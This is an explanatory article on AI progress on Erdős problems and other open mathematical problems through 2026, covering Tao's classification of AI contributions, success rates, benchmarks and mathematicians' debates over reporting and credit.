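On 11 September 2026, Tao and 24 other Fields Medalists published a declaration, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026). A week earlier, according to *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion* (Howlett, 2026), AI had solved one of the biggest open problems in mathematics. The signatories accept that AI can solve major problems in many fields, but they object to AI companies using those problems as a benchmark because they think this harms mathematics.

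The signatories' argument resembles the one in Tao's essay. Solving a famous problem used to be a reliable sign of new insight, which mathematicians then spent years discussing, simplifying and teaching. The signatories call problem solving "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding, and fear that producing true-or-false answers ever faster could damage mathematics. They also say that companies often rush to announce solutions, leaving no time to write them up properly, isolate the new ideas or cite earlier work.

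Tao's thread weakens that complaint, because if AI can draft a readable article within a day, lack of time is a poor excuse for not having one. But the signatories want more than a draft. Several people who knew the subject needed more than a day to establish how close #728 was to Pomerance's paper. Fast writing does not help much with this if the credit goes to whoever announces first. The declaration adds that AI's ideas would never become "fully alive" without mathematicians willing to develop them and pass them on.

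More than 7,000 people had signed by 18 September. Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician and AI researcher at Google DeepMind, disagreed in a reply in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026). He accepts that the true value of mathematics lies in understanding, but argues that ideas of what counts as understanding, or even as a valid proof, have always changed. The classification of finite simple groups already runs to thousands of pages, more than any one mathematician can fully absorb. He writes that it may take "a village of mathematicians" to interpret what an AI system produces, and that this is not necessarily a fault.

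Nguyen and the signatories agree that people will have to do the interpreting, but they differ over whether that is alarming. The answer depends partly on how many people are willing to do it. For #728, Sothanaphan thanks eight forum participants and Pomerance, and the proof is short and fairly elementary. The dozens of other AI submissions on the Erdős site may not attract as many readers, and many still have no expert to vouch for them.

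## How Tao's wiki page sorts AI contributions

Tao's wiki page has a section for claims pending assessment, which lists AI proofs that nobody has vouched for. The rest of the page sorts the contributions that people have looked at. The page grew out of an October 2025 announcement by OpenAI staff about old solutions that GPT-5 had found. Feng and colleagues write that the announcement drew far more attention to Bloom's site, which led to further AI results and prompted Tao to start tracking them.

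### The nine sections of early January 2026

In early January 2026, when Tao wrote his thread on #728, the page had nine sections:

1. AI solutions to open problems
2. AI solutions that people later matched with an earlier human solution
3. AI work on problems already known to be solved
4. Collaboration between people and AI
5. Literature review
6. Formalisation
7. Human work with minor AI help
8. Rewriting of an existing argument
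9. Claims pending assessment

Coloured marks showed whether a result was full, partial or a failure, regardless of its novelty. A proof is still complete if someone finds the same theorem in an old journal, and an AI system can make partial progress on a problem that nobody else has worked on. GPT-5.2 Pro's argument of 4 January was a partial result on #728, and the proof of 6 January was a full one.

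The first three sections run from most to least new, but the full list does not rank contributions by how impressive they are. The fourth section breaks the order because people and AI can solve an open problem together, which is newer than anything AI does on a problem already known to be solved. Human work with minor AI help comes seventh, below formalisation, although it can include the hardest mathematics on the page.

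The page's order reflects both what people already knew about a problem and who did the mathematics. The page did not separate these two questions, but a grid can show them separately. The examples here come from late 2025 and early 2026.

| Who did the mathematics | No earlier solution known | Earlier solution found afterwards | Solution known beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | #728 | #333 | Aristotle's second proof of #728 |
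| People and AI together | #848 | #1026 | The generalisation of #1051 |

Google DeepMind's Aletheia solved Problem #1051 by itself. Human mathematicians then worked with Aletheia and another Google system, Gemini Deep Think, to generalise the solution in a research paper.

Each cell in the top row had its own section on the page, but the whole second row shared one, which did not show whether a collaboration had produced anything new. Human work with minor AI help also had a single section. *From Solvers to Research*, a survey with Tao among its senior authors, describes a paper by Ma and Tang that seems to fit there. They used an AI assistant for early exploration but checked and wrote all the final statements and proofs themselves.

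Literature review, formalisation and rewriting do not belong in the grid because they can accompany anyone's solution. Some work could fit more than one category. For example, Aristotle's second, simpler proof of #728 could count as AI work on a solved problem or as the rewriting of an existing argument.

Neither question covers whether the method was new. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026), published in November, describes #728 as one of several problems that were "open but minor and yielded to known methods". The section heading on Tao's page did not show whether a problem had yielded to known methods, so that information had to go in a note.

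### The entries for #728

Tao's wiki page listed problem #728 in three places. Under AI solutions to open problems, it was marked as a full solution, with a note that Pomerance had used similar arguments. It was also listed under literature review for the December ChatGPT search, and under rewriting for the prose versions of the Lean proof.

These entries correspond to different parts of Tao's thread: his claim that AI had solved the problem, his caution about earlier work, and his interest in exposition. The literature search found nothing significant, but it makes sense to record it because a failed search is part of the evidence that #728 was open.

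A problem can also have several entries on the page, so counting rows would overcount the problems. For example, #728 has three entries, although AI solved it once.

Sothanaphan calls #728 the first recognised Erdős problem that an AI system solved autonomously with no earlier solution found. The claim needs both conditions because the AI argument for #333 was not new and AI did not solve #848 alone. The milestone in Tao's opening sentence was therefore a full result in the top left cell of the grid.

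### How an entry moves

Before a claim can move out of pending assessment, people have to check the proof, compare the question it answers with the one Erdős intended, establish what the human user contributed, and look for earlier solutions. A Lean proof makes the first task much easier but helps little with the others.

For #728 this took only a few days. The formal statement was short, several people were already discussing the problem, and Barreto was available to answer questions about his prompts. Other claims are harder to assess. Bloom told Quanta Magazine in the summer of 2026 that people were posting more and more papers of 100 to 200 pages in which AI had written the proof, checked it and produced the text. "But no human has read it, and no human is going to read it," he said. Such a claim could stay pending indefinitely, even if it is correct.

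A classification can change after assessment. When someone finds an earlier solution, an entry under open problems has to move, as #281 did after KoishiChan connected it with two old theorems. Such corrections almost always make a result look less new, because they usually come from finding a paper that people had missed. An entry could move back only if the supposed earlier solution turned out to be wrong or to answer a different question. Feng and colleagues accordingly describe their own classification as "at best, an upper bound on novelty".

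Judgements about who did the work can change in either direction. If Barreto's prompts for #728 had turned out to contain a mathematical hint, the entry would have belonged in the collaboration section, even though the theorem and Lean file would be unchanged.

A mark can change too, if someone finds an error or decides that the proof answers an easier question than the intended one.

### The trade-off Tao saw in mid-January

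A week after the thread, Tao thought there were enough examples to look for a general pattern. In a post of 14 January 2026, Tao described "an empirical tradeoff" between how much AI contributed to a solution and how difficult or novel the solution was. He divided the recent results into four classes, starting with those in which AI did the most:

- **Autonomous solutions.** AI solves the problem completely by itself, but the proof is short and mostly follows a standard technique. In many of these cases, people then found a very similar result with a similar proof in the literature.
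- **Modified solutions.** AI improves an existing solution, which may itself have come from a person or from AI. It might turn a partial solution into a full one or find better values for the constants in a proof.
- **Collaborations.** AI supplies crucial calculations or key steps, and the results are moderately complicated and novel.
- **Mostly human papers.** People solve one or more problems in a difficult research paper and use AI only for secondary tasks.

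The wiki page had no single scale from easy to hard. The post proposes one. According to the post, knowing who did the work helps a lot in predicting where a solution falls on that scale.

Problem #728 fits the description of an autonomous solution well, including the remark about similar results in the literature. It also partly resembles the modified solutions, because the proof of 6 January upgraded the partial proof of 4 January. AI produced both proofs, so the choice of class makes little difference to the credit. The solutions to #729 and #401 are clearer examples of modification because they adapt the argument for #728.

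The post was the first of two parts. According to The Decoder, Tao then explained that the pattern is partly a selection effect. Autonomous AI workflows are easy to run at scale, so they suit the many obscure problems that often have straightforward solutions.

Suppose an AI system tries 700 problems while a mathematician has time for three. The mathematician will probably choose problems that look deep or interesting. If the system solves ten easy problems and the mathematician, with some help from AI, solves one hard one, the record will list autonomous solutions to easy problems and a collaborative solution to a hard one. But nobody will have compared the two ways of working on the same problem. The mathematician might have solved the ten easy problems faster than the system did, and the system might have solved the hard one alone if it had run longer.

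The trade-off therefore describes what people and AI had done by January, and is weaker evidence of what either could do. However, The Decoder reports that Tao thought that about one or two per cent of the open Erdős problems were simple enough for current AI to solve with minimal human help. With 600 to 700 problems open, that is between 6 and 14. On 17 January Tao (2026) gave a similar figure for the success rate of AI tools, based on a new database that records failures as well as successes.

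The pattern had a prominent exception within months. On 20 May 2026 OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can be the same distance apart. Quanta Magazine calls this the first historically significant proof to come from an AI model. The solution was both autonomous and hard, and none of Tao's four classes covers that combination.

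### The Aletheia study

Feng and colleagues developed their own classification for the 700 problems they gave to Aletheia in December 2025. Their study reports how many attempts led to nothing, which the wiki page cannot do. On Tao's advice, they presented these figures prominently in the paper. The counts below are from the version of 5 February 2026.

Aletheia has a built-in verifier that checks its answers in ordinary language, and it returned 212 of the 700 as potentially correct. Human mathematicians first reduced these to 27 serious candidates, which experts then examined closely. The final grades for all 212 were as follows:

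| Grade | Answers |
|---|---|
| Fundamentally flawed | 137 |
| Technically correct, but not an answer to the intended problem | 50 |
| Correct for the intended problem | 13 |
| Too ambiguous to grade | 12 |

Even after the automatic check, only 13 of the 200 answers with a definite grade, or 6.5%, correctly answered the intended question. Almost four in five of the 63 technically correct answers misread the question and settled a different one. On the wiki page, such a proof could easily look like a full solution until someone compared it with Erdős's wording.

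Feng and colleagues sorted the 13 remaining answers into four categories, which correspond fairly closely to sections of the January page.

| Category in the study | Problems | Nearest place on Tao's page |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous resolution | #652, #1051 | AI solutions to open problems, full result |
| Partial AI solution | #654, #1040 | AI solutions to open problems, partial result |
| Independent rediscovery | #397, #659, #935, #1089 | AI solutions later matched with a human one |
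| Literature identification | #333, #591, #705, #992, #1105 | Literature review |

The study sorts the results only by how complete and how new they are. It has no category for collaboration because Aletheia produced every answer by itself.

The abstract groups the first two categories as four "seemingly novel" solutions and the others as nine that were already in the literature. *From Solvers to Research* gives an older split, with five solutions in the novel group and eight in the other. Between the versions, one more result moved out of the novel group, although nobody had found a mistake in the mathematics. Feng and colleagues report that the number of novel solutions fell again after they made the results public.

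Both classifications apply to attempts, not problems, so two attempts at the same problem can fall into different categories. For problem #333, Aletheia identified a published paper that contained the solution, so its answer counts as literature identification. Barreto's attempt, which he had presented as new, counts as a solution that people later matched with an earlier one.

The two systems can also classify similar cases differently. Problems #652 and #281 both reduce immediately to published results. Feng and colleagues still call Aletheia's solution of #652 an autonomous resolution, but Tao reclassified #281. The cases differ in that Aletheia itself connected #652 to the published results, while a person made the connection for #281.

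Feng and colleagues are also inconsistent about #281. They say it turned out to be redundant with the literature, but include it in their table of novel autonomous results. They note in a footnote that the AI proof differs from the earlier one, which a single label cannot show.

Mathematicians could disagree even about whether a proof was correct. Five of them graded Aletheia's original answer to #1051. Four accepted it, while the fifth marked it wrong because it justified an important step only by appealing to "standard comparison theorems". They debated this without reaching agreement, so the paper uses the answer from another run. The proof of #728 did not raise this kind of dispute because Lean had checked every step.

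### How the page changed later in 2026

The page grew and its organisation changed between January and June. In February, Scientific American reported that AI had helped move about 100 Erdős problems to solved status since October, mostly by finding existing solutions. A list headed by AI solutions to open problems represented that work poorly, since most of it belonged under literature review.

By June 2026 the page sorted each contribution in three ways, as the slides *AI and Math State of the Art* describe. *AI and Math State of the Art* (2026) lists them as:

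- **A primary role**, for who did the mathematics. AI could work alone, alongside existing literature, by building on literature, or with people.
- **A secondary role**, for supporting tasks such as literature search, formalisation, rewriting and computation.
- **A status**, which separated full solutions from candidate solutions, partial results, incorrect proofs and arguments with major gaps.

This fixed much of what was confusing about the January list. Supporting tasks no longer appeared in the same sequence as solutions. The status labels were also more informative than three colours. An argument with a major gap may be worth repairing, and a candidate solution may be entirely correct, so neither belongs with proofs shown to be wrong. The primary role still combined the two questions from the grid, but in a more orderly way, dividing AI's own work by its relation to the literature and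 keeping collaborations together.

*From Solvers to Research* gives counts from a later version of the page, accessed on 4 September 2026. By then, a notice on the page said that updates had stopped and that the latest data were from 30 June.

| Category | Different problems | Entries |
|---|---|---|
| AI standalone | 57 | 61 |
| AI alongside literature | 24 | 25 |
| AI building on literature | 37 | 38 |
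| Human–AI collaboration | 116 | 132 |
| Literature search | 77 | 84 |
| Formalisation | 184 | 185 |
| Rewriting | 9 | 10 |
| Computation | 3 | 3 |

The first three categories are for work with "non-significant" human involvement. They differ in whether people had found no comparable literature, found it afterwards, or knew of it beforehand. "AI building on literature" is much closer to the modified solutions in Tao's January post than anything in the original nine sections was.

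"Comparable" is a looser test than "already solved". No earlier paper states the theorem for #728, which favours listing the AI solution as standalone, but one could reasonably argue that Pomerance's paper puts it in the category of AI working alongside literature. Moving it there would not mean that anyone had found an earlier solution.

The word "significant" also leaves room for judgement. *From Solvers to Research* recommends recording what people did at each stage instead of defining a threshold. The record would include who chose the problem, supplied definitions or references, corrected the problem's meaning, searched for earlier work and wrote the text. For #728, it would separate the human work on the question from the AI work on the proof.

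For 86 entries, no one knew of comparable literature when the AI did its work. People later found some for 25 of them, or 29%. The true share may well be higher, because the newest entries had been open to scrutiny for only a few weeks when the data ended. This figure is weak evidence about solved problems in particular, because the entries also include partial, incorrect and unverified results.

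The totals also do not measure how good AI is at each task. Formalisation has more than three times as many problems as standalone work, but people chose what to attempt and what to report, and the page does not give the total number of attempts. The categories overlap as well. *AI and Math State of the Art* reports that the page included an explicit statement that it was not a benchmark.

In August 2026, Quanta Magazine reported that Tao had stepped away from the Erdős problem community to get work done. The page is no longer updated, so it doesn't include earlier solutions that people have found since June, and some of its 57 standalone problems may now be in the wrong category. It also lacks newer AI results, such as the solutions to three more Erdős problems that OpenAI announced on 1 August.

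## What the solution showed about AI's ability in mathematics

Tao called the solution of #728 a milestone and took it to demonstrate a "genuine increase in capability". As far as anyone knows, it was the first solution of its kind, which is enough to make it a milestone. An increase in capability is hard to establish with one solution, because an older model might also have solved #728 if someone had asked it, and the new one might fail on almost every similar problem.

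A test from the same month supports Tao's assessment, though. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.2 Pro solved 15 of 48 tasks, or 31%, in the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a collection of very difficult problems with known answers. Google's Gemini 3 Pro solved 19% and the ordinary GPT-5.2 solved 17%. GPT-5.2 Pro was the first model to solve four of its 15 tasks.

### What one solution could establish

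In his congress essay, Tao writes the general claim about AI and research mathematics as a template that uses the word "some" eight times: some AI tools, at some expense and with some supervision, will accomplish some research tasks in some fields, with some success rate, and so on. People who argue about what AI can do have often filled in each "some" differently.

GPT-5.2 Pro and Aristotle solved #728, a number theory problem, with light human supervision, and the proof was verified in Lean. But one success does not show how often these tools succeed, and the problem was fairly easy by research standards.

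On his wiki page, Tao warned against reading more into such results. According to The Decoder, the page says that the difficulty of Erdős problems varies by "several orders of magnitude", so raw counts of solutions are misleading. Ten solutions to passing remarks may represent less mathematics than one solution to a central question. The page also says that many of the easier problems have never received serious study, so a 50-year-old problem solved by AI may not have resisted 50 years of effort.

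In February 2026 Tao spoke of "cheap wins" and of what an expert could have done in half a day. This suggests that #728 was a modest result, but it also helps explain why AI was useful. With about 650 problems open, spending half a day on each would take an expert more than a year of working days, and most of that time would produce nothing, because nobody knows in advance which problems are easy. In Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived*, Tao describes the models as very good at searching long lists for easy problems, a job he calls "tedious and thankless". In January, then, the models' advantage over experts was mostly that they could keep trying one problem after another.

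### How often the models succeeded

Tao also told Quanta Magazine that the models were achieving "scattered successes among a big sea of unreported failures". A list of solutions therefore does not show the number of attempts.

Paata Ivanisvili and Mehmet Mars Seven built a database to record attempts of both kinds. The Decoder cited it in January and reported a success rate of one to two per cent, with most successes on the easier problems.

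In this figure, "solved" means only that a model produced output claiming a solution, as the database's own page, *Problem Hunting with LLMs*, explains. Such claims can be wrong, and Aletheia's answers usually were, even after its own verifier had approved them. Counting the labels would therefore measure how often models claim success, and someone would have to check the proofs to find the success rate. The attempts also came from several models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini Deep Think and Opus 4.5, so the figure does not describe GPT-5.2 Pro in particular.

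Tao's own estimate of one to two per cent is for the share of open problems within AI's reach, which is different from the success rate, though the figures look the same. A thousand failed attempts at the hardest problems would lower the success rate without changing that share.

In May, a Google DeepMind team announced that its agent had resolved 9 of 353 Erdős problems, or 2.5%, for a few hundred dollars per problem. But Adamczewski and Bloom point out that the nine were formal statements, some of them parts or variants of the same problem. The nine statements came from seven numbered problems, four of which the agent unambiguously resolved.

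Researchers can report an AI system's failures along with its successes. In 2025 Tao and three colleagues tried AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that evolves computer programs, on 67 problems. According to Quanta Magazine, the system slightly improved the best known answer on 23, matched it on 36 and fell short on the other eight.

### What the reports left out

The Decoder's article on #728 has "on its own" in a heading, but further down it includes most of Tao's caveats, about the feedback, the varying difficulty of the problems, the incomplete literature searches and the unreported failures. Readers have to go past the heading to understand Tao's position fairly well. The Decoder's article on the FrontierMath test then reduces the story to one sentence, in which GPT-5 "has reportedly solved Erdős problems on its own".

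The coverage of #1196, which ChatGPT solved in April, had other flaws. Physics World's *AI-led solutions of Erdős problems spark debate over the future of mathematics* (2026) describes it as a problem that people had worked on for 60 years without success. Specialists had tried and failed to solve it, which makes it very different from #728. But Tao attributed their failure to "a slight wrong turn at move one" that they had all made, and said the problem was perhaps easier than expected.

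The article also says that the model's route led naturally to a correct proof in less than a page, and quotes the Stanford mathematician Jared Duker Lichtman comparing it to the perfect proofs that Erdős imagined in God's book. Lichtman was praising the idea rather than the text. He told Scientific American that ChatGPT's raw output was "actually quite poor" and that an expert had to work out what it meant.

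AI companies had a commercial reason to leave out the failures. When OpenAI announced in May that its model had solved the unit distance problem, it said AI had solved the problem "autonomously" and called the proof "an important milestone". Tao had also used the word "milestone" for #728. The announcement says that OpenAI was testing the model on a collection of Erdős problems and that "in this case" it produced a proof, but not how the model did on the other problems. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) complains that the most impressive results had come from inside AI companies, which disclosed little about the experiments behind them.

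OpenAI announced ten more results on 1 August and said it had spent less than $2,000 on each. Willison (2026), in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, noted that it had not said how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without solving them. Noam Brown of OpenAI wrote, in a comment reproduced by thezvi in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, that they had tried "other major problems without success". His comment is more candid than most announcements, but it doesn't say how many problems they tried.

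### Problem #1196

The first real test of Tao's January assessment was #1196, which Erdős posed in 1966. It concerns primitive sets, in which no number divides another. A set's total is the sum of 1/(a log a) over every number a in the set. The primes form a primitive set with a total of about 1.64, and Lichtman proved in 2022 that no primitive set has a higher total. Erdős also guessed that the maximum total approaches 1 as the smallest number allowed in the set grows. Lichtman had tried to prove this too but got stuck.

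Liam Price gave the problem to GPT-5.4 Pro in a single prompt. According to Castelvecchi (2026), in *AI is transforming mathematics. Will it conquer the field?*, people who had tried the problem began by rephrasing it in terms of probability. The model kept the original formulation and used a formula well known in related areas that nobody had thought to apply here. Physics World mistakenly reverses this, attributing the probabilistic framing to Erdős. Lichtman compared the model's approach to a chess opening that players had overlooked out of habit.

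In January, Tao had described AI as solving Erdős problems with "existing methods". The solution to #1196 also used an existing formula, but using it for this problem was new, and Tao and Lichtman soon saw other applications. Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto, who had been unimpressed by earlier AI solutions to Erdős problems, called this one "reasonably interesting". Tao told Scientific American that it was "a nice achievement" whose long-term significance was still unclear.

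### The unit distance problem

The unit distance problem, #90 on Bloom's site, is much more significant. The goal is to find the largest possible number of pairs exactly one unit apart among n points in a plane. Four points at the corners of a unit square give four such pairs. Squashing the square into a rhombus made of two equilateral triangles gives five, because one diagonal also has length 1. Erdős conjectured in 1946 that for large n the number of pairs is at most about n^(1 + C/log log n), where C is a constant. The exponent slowly approaches 1, so the number of pairs would grow only slightly faster than the number of points.

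Most experts believed him. OpenAI's model found arrangements with more pairs than the conjecture allows. It used tools from algebraic number theory, a distant field that nobody had successfully applied to this question. Tim Gowers, a Fields Medallist, wrote that he would have recommended the paper to the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the most selective journals, "without any hesitation", and that no earlier AI proof came close. According to Quanta Magazine, mathematicians substantially improved on the result within weeks. Bloom and three others used related techniques to disprove a version of Erdős's conjecture on sums and products.

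None of Tao's usual reasons for discounting an AI solution applies to #90. The problem was famous, many people had worked on it, and the solution introduced ideas that changed what others could do. In January, Tao had suggested that even moderately difficult Erdős problems might remain beyond AI's ability, but AI solved one of the best-known Erdős problems four months later.

### The Riemann hypothesis

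No result shows more about how far AI's ability has come since #728 than the Riemann hypothesis, although it is not an Erdős problem. The hypothesis concerns the points where the zeta function equals zero. The positions of these zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. Apart from some trivial ones, all the zeros lie in a vertical strip, and Bernhard Riemann suggested in 1859 that they are all on its centre line.

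For more than 160 years, nobody could exclude zeros from any part of the strip except a sliver that becomes ever narrower. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released a 199-page AI proof that excludes them from a quarter of the strip. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) quotes the mathematician Frank Calegari as saying that no one had imagined proving such a strong intermediate result without proving the whole hypothesis.

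A proof of the whole Riemann Hypothesis followed about six weeks later. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a 17.4-million-line Lean proof found with the company's AI, Claude. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, recalls that someone had asked him at dinner the evening before whether an AI proof was still several years away, and that he had answered that one could no longer be sure of such things. The Lean community certified the proof on 21 November.

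The discount for neglected problems does not apply to the Riemann hypothesis. Riemann made what he called "some fleeting vain attempts" to prove it, and generations of the best number theorists tried after him. However, the solution of #728 has a stronger claim to autonomy. Alpöge says that he guided the approach to the Riemann hypothesis until, near the end, Claude "far outpaced" him. That proof would probably count as a collaboration under the definition of autonomy applied to #728, which requires that people supply no mathematical ideas.

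### Which of Tao's limits still apply

Some of Tao's caveats described the models available in January and are now out of date. AI no longer depends on standard techniques, it can solve problems that many experts have tried, and the trade-off he saw between autonomy and difficulty no longer holds. Other people's descriptions of AI's limits went out of date just as quickly. On 21 May Castelvecchi reported that current models could write proofs of three or four pages at most, and that a hundred pages was beyond even Google's internal systems. OpenAI had announced its 18-page proof of the unit distance result the day before, and the 199-page proof came less than five months later.

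Erdős problems mostly come from number theory, combinatorics and graph theory, which suit language models unusually well. Solving problems in one field is poor evidence of ability in another, so it was fair to doubt that success with Erdős problems would carry over. Bloom told Physics World in May that, as far as he knew, AI had done nothing interesting in category theory, a highly abstract field. OpenAI's October release covered most broad areas of mathematics, which weakens the doubt considerably.

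Tao's other caveats concern how to weigh evidence, and they still apply as models improve. For example, the age of a problem is a bad measure of its difficulty. This caveat makes the solution of #728 much less impressive, but it would not diminish a solution of the Riemann hypothesis, because there is ample evidence that people have tried to solve it.

How much unreported failures matter also depends on the question. A single AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis would show that AI can help prove it, even if a thousand earlier attempts had failed. But mathematicians who want to know what to expect from the same system next week need the number of failures and the cost. Failures matter more for #728 because even a system that rarely succeeds can be expected to solve a few easy problems from a large pool.

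Tao returned to this in his congress lecture in the summer. He said that there were by then many data points on AI's ability, but that people had gathered most of them without scientific controls. Announcements reported successes and left out failures, and often did not disclose the number of attempts, the amount of human help, the computing power used, or how much of the answer was already in the literature. He added that people sometimes confuse whether AI can do research mathematics with whether they want it to. Adamczewski and Bloom add that nobody was systematically giving different models the same problems. Without such comparisons, it is hard to date an increase in capability like the one Tao had claimed to see in January.

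### First Proof

The First Proof project tries to meet these standards with problems that mathematicians have solved but not published. In its first round, in February 2026, anyone could submit AI solutions within a week, and the entrants used varying amounts of human help. Quanta Magazine reports that the models solved over half of the ten problems. However, almost all the submissions were in ordinary language, and in May Castelvecchi wrote that it was still unclear whether some of them were correct.

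The organisers ran the second round themselves. They gave ten new problems to four AI systems that used models publicly available on 28 May, and received 39 submissions. Thirty expert referees assessed these as a journal would, with two or three referees for each submission and neither side knowing the other's identity. At least one submission passed for seven of the ten problems. Computing cost tens to hundreds of dollars per problem.

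This is much better evidence than a list of announcements because it includes the three failures. However, the seven solutions combine the best efforts of four systems, so any single system may not have solved that many. The problems were also known to be solvable, because a human expert had already found a fairly short proof of each. An open problem may be beyond every known method, or even impossible to settle. A system could therefore do very well on First Proof and still rarely solve anything that experts cannot.

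### FrontierMath Erdős

Bloom was among those who had criticized using his site to measure AI's progress. He objected that the problems differ enormously in difficulty, importance and the effort people had put into them, and that many of the ones AI had solved were obscure. He still thinks this about the list as a whole. But in his paper with Adamczewski, he singles out the AI solutions to #90, #146 and #183, all famous problems with many papers about them, and calls them "a watershed moment". The solutions to #146 and #183 were among OpenAI's August results. Bloom responded by picking out the problems that would make a good test.

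He chose the open problems he considered hardest and most interesting, and required that a human solution to any of them would merit a paper in a high-level journal. The list had 68 statements covering 65 numbered problems. Bloom roughly estimated that AI had previously solved only three to five Erdős problems of this quality. Problem #728 would have fallen far short of this standard.

Five models each got one attempt at each statement, with limits of $300 and 72 hours, and had to produce a complete Lean proof or disproof. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra resolved two statements, or 3%. Two older OpenAI models and two versions of Anthropic's Claude Fable resolved none. At Astra's success rate, each solution costs about $10,000, which Adamczewski and Bloom reasonably consider modest for an important open problem.

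The testers left a third success, GPT-6 Astra's disproof of #1, out of the score because its corrected cost of $405 was just over the cost limit. They had first calculated the model's costs using an older model's prices because OpenAI had not yet published the real ones, which were about twice as high.

That problem is a good measure of how far AI had come since January. It asks how small the largest number in a set of n whole numbers can be if no two different selections from the set have the same sum. The powers of 2 have this property, so 1, 2, 4 and 8 qualify, but 3, 5, 6 and 7 do slightly better because their largest is 7. The problem dates from 1931, when Erdős was 18, and he described it as perhaps his first serious problem. He conjectured that the largest number must be at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. The model disproved this by showing that the fraction can be as small as one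 likes.

Further attempts, with larger budgets and different settings, brought GPT-6 Astra's total to five of the 68, at a cost of more than $220,000. They also show that the 3% score is not a 3% chance on each problem:

| Problem | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|
| #74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| #126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| #1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| #548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
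| #571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |

The model solved two of the problems every time and made no progress on most of the others, however often it tried. All 172 complete attempts at 56 of the remaining statements failed. Success depended much more on the choice of problem than on luck, and the database's January results showed the same pattern with far easier problems.

The scores may understate what the models can do, because a model that finds a correct argument still has to write it in Lean, which can take more work than finding it. The 18-page proof of the unit distance result took 1.2 million lines to formalise because it relied on a deep theorem that Lean's library did not yet contain. Epoch AI concluded in September that AI breakthroughs on problems of this quality were "real but still fairly uncommon".

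They soon became more common. By 29 October, 17 of the 68 statements had a solution, according to Epoch AI's benchmark page, many of them from OpenAI's October release. This 25% is not comparable with the 3%, because it includes solutions by anyone, with any method and budget, but the first results were still out of date within two months. Later models may also have seen some of the answers in training, so a fair comparison between models will eventually have to use the problems that are still open.

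### The October release

OpenAI's release of 6 October partly addressed Tao's complaints about reporting. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI promised statistics on attempted problems and estimates of the computing power used. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports 722 papers in 372 groups, from about 4,000 problems given to the model.

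According to Leech and colleagues, the model fully solved 63% of the 372 problems, or about 234, and proved special cases of another 27%. About 42% came with a complete Lean proof. Within four days OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14. Only 21% of the results were counterexamples, so the model was mostly proving general statements.

Successful attempts used the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro on average. If each failed attempt used as much, the model used more than 30 hours for each problem on which it made progress. The proof about the zeta function did not come from the standard procedure, so the amount of computation it used is unknown. OpenAI published its prompts for only ten of the results, so outsiders largely can't judge how much human guidance went into the rest.

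With numbers of attempts available, one can at last set the success rates of 2026 side by side:

| When | What the AI systems tried | Share with a result |
|---|---|---|
| January | Erdős problems in the Ivanisvili–Seven database | 1–2% |
| May | 353 formalised Erdős statements | 2.5% |
| September | 68 of the hardest Erdős problems, best model | 3% |
| October | About 4,000 major open problems | 9%, or 6% counting only full solutions |

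The last column understates how quickly AI improved, because a success rate, like a raw count, doesn't show how hard the problems were. In January the successes were mostly obscure questions that an expert could settle in half a day, but by October they included problems that experts had failed to solve for decades.
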